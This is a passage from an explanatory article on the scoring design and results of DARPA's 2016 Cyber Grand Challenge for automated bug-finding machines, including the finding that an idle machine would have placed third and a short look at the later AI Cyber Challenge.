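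In one scheme, sham teams would submit attacks that all contained a secret marker, and their partner would block any input with the marker without fixing the real flaw. If DARPA had graded programs by the share of all attacks they blocked, a partner facing two attacks from the author and 98 from sham teams would have blocked 98 per cent. Under the actual formula, its Reference value would be 0, and so would its score. DARPA also refused to add competitors' attacks to the author's set, because sham teams could have filled it with attacks that their partner was known to block.

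In another scheme, sham teams would plant flaws in their own repaired programs and tell their partner how to trigger them. The partner could then score easily if teams earned points for every rival's program they broke. DARPA therefore scored Evaluation by testing each proof only against the original program, and a working proof earned the same reward however many rivals' programs it also broke.

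A team could carry out the fourth scheme alone. Thousands of different overlong names can crash the greeting program, and a machine might submit each one as a separate discovery. To reject the duplicates, the judges would have had to decide when two inputs exposed the same flaw, which was the kind of subjective judgment DARPA wanted to avoid. DARPA therefore accepted only one proof per program, so a machine that found three different flaws in a program got no more credit for its proofs than a machine that found one.

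The safeguards could also penalise honest work. After the first practice event, a competitor pointed out that some programs contained flaws for which the author had supplied no attack. A machine that repaired only such a flaw could score 0 because it blocked none of the author's attacks. DARPA kept the formula, citing the danger of collusion, but said it had refined its procedures before the second practice event.

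DARPA planned to leave a few diagnostic programs out of the ranking. It published an encrypted list of them before the qualifying event and released the key afterwards, so that anyone could check that DARPA had not chosen the programs after seeing the scores.

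## How the design performed in 2015 and 2016, and what followed

### The qualifying event

On 3 June 2015, DARPA gave every competitor's machine the same 131 unfamiliar programs and 24 hours to repair their flaws and prove that the flaws existed. Of the 104 teams that had registered the year before, 28 got through the practice events to take part (DARPA, 2015). According to The Verge's *DARPA’s quest for automated bug-hunters is heating up*, 15 of the 28 machines suffered catastrophic failures as soon as the event began, so 13 working machines competed for seven places in the final.

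A typical capture-the-flag contest gives experts 48 hours to work on about ten programs, according to DARPA. The machines had to handle about 26 times as many programs per hour. Some machines secured a program in less than an hour.

DARPA knew of 590 flaws in the programs. In Pellerin's account, Walker told reporters that for each flaw, at least one machine produced a repair that blocked it, but no single machine came close to blocking them all. Blocking all of them required someone to pick the best repairs from the whole field. DARPA could do that because it could test the repairs against the program authors' attacks, which a company defending real software would not have.

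Proofs are better evidence of analysis than repairs, because a repair could block a flaw that the machine had never found. Walker said the machines proved at least one flaw in 73 per cent of the programs, while Legitimate Business Syndicate put the number at more than 99 of the 131, or about 76 per cent. Walker had also seen "very effective point patching", or repairs aimed at a particular flaw. He said this was some of the most convincing evidence his team had when it was considering whether to hold the contest's second year.

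Three of the finalists came from the Proposal Track. They were ForAllSecure, the University of California, Berkeley's team CodeJitsu, and TECHx, which combined GrammaTech with the University of Virginia. Four came from the Open Track:

- Shellphish, a group of graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara
- DeepRed, a team of engineers from the defence company Raytheon
- disekt, four capture-the-flag players working out of a technology incubator in Georgia
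- CSDS, a professor and a postdoctoral researcher from the University of Idaho

If all seven funded teams were among the 28, three of the seven reached the final, compared with four of the 21 Open Track teams. At the planned rates, DARPA paid the funded teams $7.5 million before the final, including $3 million to the four it eliminated. It therefore spent $2.5 million per funded finalist and only $750,000 per Open Track finalist, but funded teams took the top two places.

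Shellphish's entry is the best argument for having kept both the funded track and the Open Track. The team's laboratory was too busy to bid for funding, according to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017). A group of students later entered on the Open Track and built a machine in two and a half weeks. It qualified even though, by their own account, it crashed more often than the programs it was supposed to crash.

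### The final's scoring

The final ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours on 4 August 2016. Each team had loaded its software onto a DARPA computer with about 1,000 processor cores and had to disconnect from it the day before. DARPA introduced 82 new challenges, each consisting of one or more connected programs, and usually had about 15 active at a time. Every machine ran its own copy of each program. It could replace that copy, filter the network traffic reaching it, and attack its six rivals' copies.

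DARPA still multiplied Availability, Security and Evaluation, and now added up the results over all programs and rounds. Security was 2 if no rival broke the machine's copy of a program in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals whose copies the machine broke, so breaking two of the six gave 1 + 2/6, or 1.33.

A proof also had to achieve more in the final than in the qualifying event, where a suitable crash was enough. In the final, a machine had to make the program crash with values agreed beforehand with the referee in two of the processor's registers. One of these held the address of the next instruction, so success meant that an attacker could take control. Alternatively, the machine could read four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory.

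DARPA dropped the authors' reference attacks. Price and colleagues explain that the designers expected machines to keep changing their programs, so an attack prepared for the original would probably stop working after the first round. But without reference attacks, a machine could again score by changing nothing, a weakness DARPA had removed from the qualifying formula in 2014. An untouched program earned 2 points in every round in which no rival broke it.

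Replacing a program took it offline for a round, with an Availability score of 0. During that round, rivals could download the new version and look for flaws in it. The designers also wanted to discourage constant replacement, since real businesses rarely tolerate downtime.

### When patching was worth it

These rules affected a machine's best strategy, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that its patches work perfectly, its own attacks add nothing to its score, and it notices a successful attack at once and submits a patch in the same round. If it patches in advance, it loses the 2 points that the program would have earned while offline. If it waits, it loses nothing unless a rival breaks the program, in which case it loses 1 point in the round of the attack and 2 in the round offline.

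| Strategy | Points lost if no rival breaks the program | Points lost if a rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in advance | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, then patch | 0 | 3 |

If the chance of a successful attack is p, a team that waits loses 3p points on average. Patching in advance is better only if 3p is greater than 2, that is, if p is greater than two thirds.

The machines broke 20 of the 82 challenges, or about 24 per cent. At that rate, a team that waited for an attack before patching would have lost an average of 0.73 points per challenge, compared with 2 for patching in advance. Price and colleagues also conclude that teams would have scored higher by patching only in response to attacks.

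The assumption about noticing attacks is the most doubtful. Shellphish found it very hard to tell whether a rival had exploited a program, because a crash didn't always mean a successful attack. A machine loses another point for each further round of delay if the attacks continue, so one that is d rounds late should patch in advance when p exceeds 2 ÷ (3 + d). At 24 per cent, advance patching would be the better choice only if the machine were at least six rounds late. Faulty patches would make advance patching even less attractive.

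Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70 per cent of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifying event. That is slightly above two thirds, so its decision to patch almost everything was defensible given that forecast. But Shellphish didn't account for how much harder the proofs would be in the final. Its machine, Mechanical Phish, found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 into working attacks, partly because of bugs in its software.

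The patches also did more damage than Shellphish had expected from its tests, which had suggested that fewer than 2 per cent would break a program or slow it unacceptably. In the final, its machine made patches for 78 challenges and had to withdraw 17 of them. Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime, more than the gap between its score and the winner's.

### The results and the machine that did nothing

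ForAllSecure's machine, Mayhem, won, with TECHx second and Shellphish third. The scores, which DARPA multiplied by 100, and the attack figures come from Team Shellphish:

| Place | Team and machine | Track | Score | Challenges it broke | Challenges on which rivals broke its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ForAllSecure, Mayhem | Proposal | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | TECHx, Xandra | Proposal | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
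| 3 | Shellphish, Mechanical Phish | Open | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | DeepRed, Rubeus | Open | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | CodeJitsu, Galactica | Proposal | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | CSDS, Jima | Open | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| 7 | disekt, Crspy | Open | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish broke the most challenges and lost the fewest, yet came third. Its makers recalculated its score under other strategies, with everyone else's actions unchanged. If it had never patched, it would have come second with 267,065 points. If it had delayed each patch until after launching its own attack, it would have won with 271,506.

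They then calculated that a machine that connected and did nothing would have scored 255,678 and taken third place from Mechanical Phish. In *The Only Winning Move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) independently calculated 258,500 from DARPA's score files, also enough for third. The totals differ because Shellphish counted a program as broken in every round after the first successful attack on anyone's copy, while fuzyll counted only the rounds in which an attack succeeded.

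Both estimates may be too high. An attack that failed because every rival had patched the flaw might still have worked on an idle machine, as fuzyll points out. Machines might also have held back attacks that they had determined would fail. Shellphish doubted that this happened often, because Mayhem had patched only ten programs.

Mayhem's victory is further evidence that machines lost few points by being inactive. It stalled around the middle of the contest and submitted its last successful attack in round 49. From then on, by fuzyll's figures, it scored roughly what an idle machine would have scored, and it still won. A perfect machine would have scored 568,800, more than twice Mayhem's total.

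According to fuzyll, the design was sound and the do-nothing result mainly reflected how hard the task was. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* attributes the result to the scores that teams happened to achieve and argues that nobody should judge DARPA by it. The idle machine's ranking did depend on weak attackers, since it would have scored only 142,200 if rivals had broken every program in every round. But DARPA chose to reward untouched programs without knowing how strong the attackers would be. Reference attacks written by each program's author would have prevented the problem, because an idle machine leaves the original programs unchanged and the attacks would have kept working.

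Small measurement errors probably affected the lower places too. In a challenge's first round, all seven machines ran identical programs and should have received identical Availability scores, but their averages differed by up to 1.6 percentage points, with Shellphish the lowest. Shellphish calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' scores could have changed the order below first place. One service could also slow others on the same computer. After Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the scores of its other patched programs fell sharply, and it withdrew all those patches.

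### Filters, decoys and back doors

Only two teams used network filters, according to Shellphish. DARPA had expected filters to be popular and deducted points for any delay they caused. Teams could not measure that delay beforehand, so most avoided the risk. The filters they did use were simple and cut off connections containing what looked like an address in the secret page. The final therefore hardly tested network defence, one of DARPA's five areas of excellence.

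One exchange came close to what DARPA had hoped for. *DARPA CGC Recap*, a post on the Dailydave security mailing list, describes a machine that patched a program to stop attackers from running their own instructions in part of its memory. The attacking machine got around this by stringing together fragments of the program's existing code. The defender then deployed a filter that blocked the first bytes of the secret page's address, and the attack failed. According to the post, the exchange was faster than very good human experts could have managed.

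Consensus evaluation worked less well than planned. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. Shellphish considered rivals' patched programs too dangerous to study thoroughly, because teams could add code that crashed or overloaded analysis tools. It ran only quick checks on them and knew of no team that did more. The round offline was a heavy penalty that DARPA had imposed partly so that rivals could study new patches, but teams barely used the opportunity.

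Teams found other uses for the sharing rule. One team planted a decoy in most of its replacement programs, an obvious overflow much like the one in the greeting program. The flaw looked exploitable in common analysis tools, but it was unreachable on the contest hardware, where a processor instruction behaved differently. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Other teams hid back doors in their patched programs so they could attack any rival that copied them, but no rival did.

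One team's attacks read the secret bytes and then put the victim's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time and could slow the victim's other services. The organisers did not measure whether this lowered anyone's score. They had limited each machine to ten attacks per round on each rival's service, to prevent it from swamping rivals with traffic. Failed attacks carried no penalty, so one team sent random guesses at the secret when it had nothing better, and one guess was correct.

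The organisers had wanted machines to repair individual flaws instead of adding general protections, and relied on performance penalties to encourage this. But the test programs were so small that even one extra page of memory could ruin a score. To make them larger, DARPA embedded a PDF file in each program and code that did a pointless calculation on it. Teams discovered the padding in practice and removed it, which left room to add general protections with little penalty.

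Price and colleagues advise future organisers against using elapsed time as a measure, because small variations in the network and operating system can distort it. They also say that measurements should be repeatable and that competitors should know exactly what the organisers are measuring. DARPA had kept some details vague to prevent teams from gaming the score, and some teams misjudged the penalties as a result. Price and colleagues also recommend testing a scoring rule on imaginary teams, including one that does nothing, and suggest that reference attacks in the final might have encouraged better defences.

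### Walker's verdict and the cost

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker said the contest had achieved its main goal, a "clear proof of principle" that machines could defend software quickly and on a large scale. He was more cautious about the machines in a speech quoted in the Department of War's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*, where he compared them to Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race but could not drive in traffic. The machines worked only on a very simple operating system, used enormous computing power on small programs, and found flaws less complex than those in real software.

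The machines found flaws, attacked them and wrote patches without human help, which showed that all three could be automated for small programs. The evidence on defence is weaker, because the scoring gave teams good reason to leave most programs unchanged. Mayhem then played against human teams in DEF CON's own contest and finished last.

According to Pellerin, DARPA had spent $55 million on the contest by July 2016. Microsoft Research gives the cost as $58 million. The figures are compatible because the first predates the $3.75 million in final prizes.

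### After the contest

Walker's fixed term at DARPA was ending by the time of the final, and he later joined Microsoft Research. His projects there included Project Freta, which inspects the memory of cloud computers for signs of intruders, and an open-source fuzzing platform for software developers. In November 2026 he was still a research manager at the company. In *Learn the rules* (2026), a Microsoft Research podcast episode about his career, Walker says that difficult problems require curiosity, judgment, agility and an understanding of the rules.

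DARPA again asked teams to build cyber reasoning systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams advanced from the semifinal, held at DEF CON in August 2024, and were due to receive $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). The final's programme listed Walker for an "Autonomous System Demo" (AIxCC, 2025).

The new contest replaced small invented programs with open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. This was a much better test of whether the methods worked outside an artificial environment. It also gave up some of the control Walker had wanted in 2013, when he chose unfamiliar programs so that stored knowledge would not help. Competitors could now use large language models, which are trained on vast collections of text and code that probably included some of the software.

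Team Atlanta won, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The team's leader, Taesoo Kim, said in an interview for OpenSSF's open-source security podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that the team was sceptical of AI at first. It ended up combining language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution, the main techniques of 2016. DARPA reports that all seven finalists released their systems as open source. Only one Cyber Grand Challenge finalist, Shellphish, had done so by January 2017.

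Kim and several teammates then joined Microsoft. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes work there that extends from Windows to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system far more complicated than DECREE.

Walker had claimed in 2014 that only full automation would work. In March 2026, the security leaders Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Their assessment supports Walker's view that machines need to repair software as well as search it for flaws. In his 2016 figures, most of the delay came before anyone discovered a flaw, so faster discovery would leave repair as the main source of delay. Full automation may still not be necessary, because engineers who check patches written by AI might also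 keep up.
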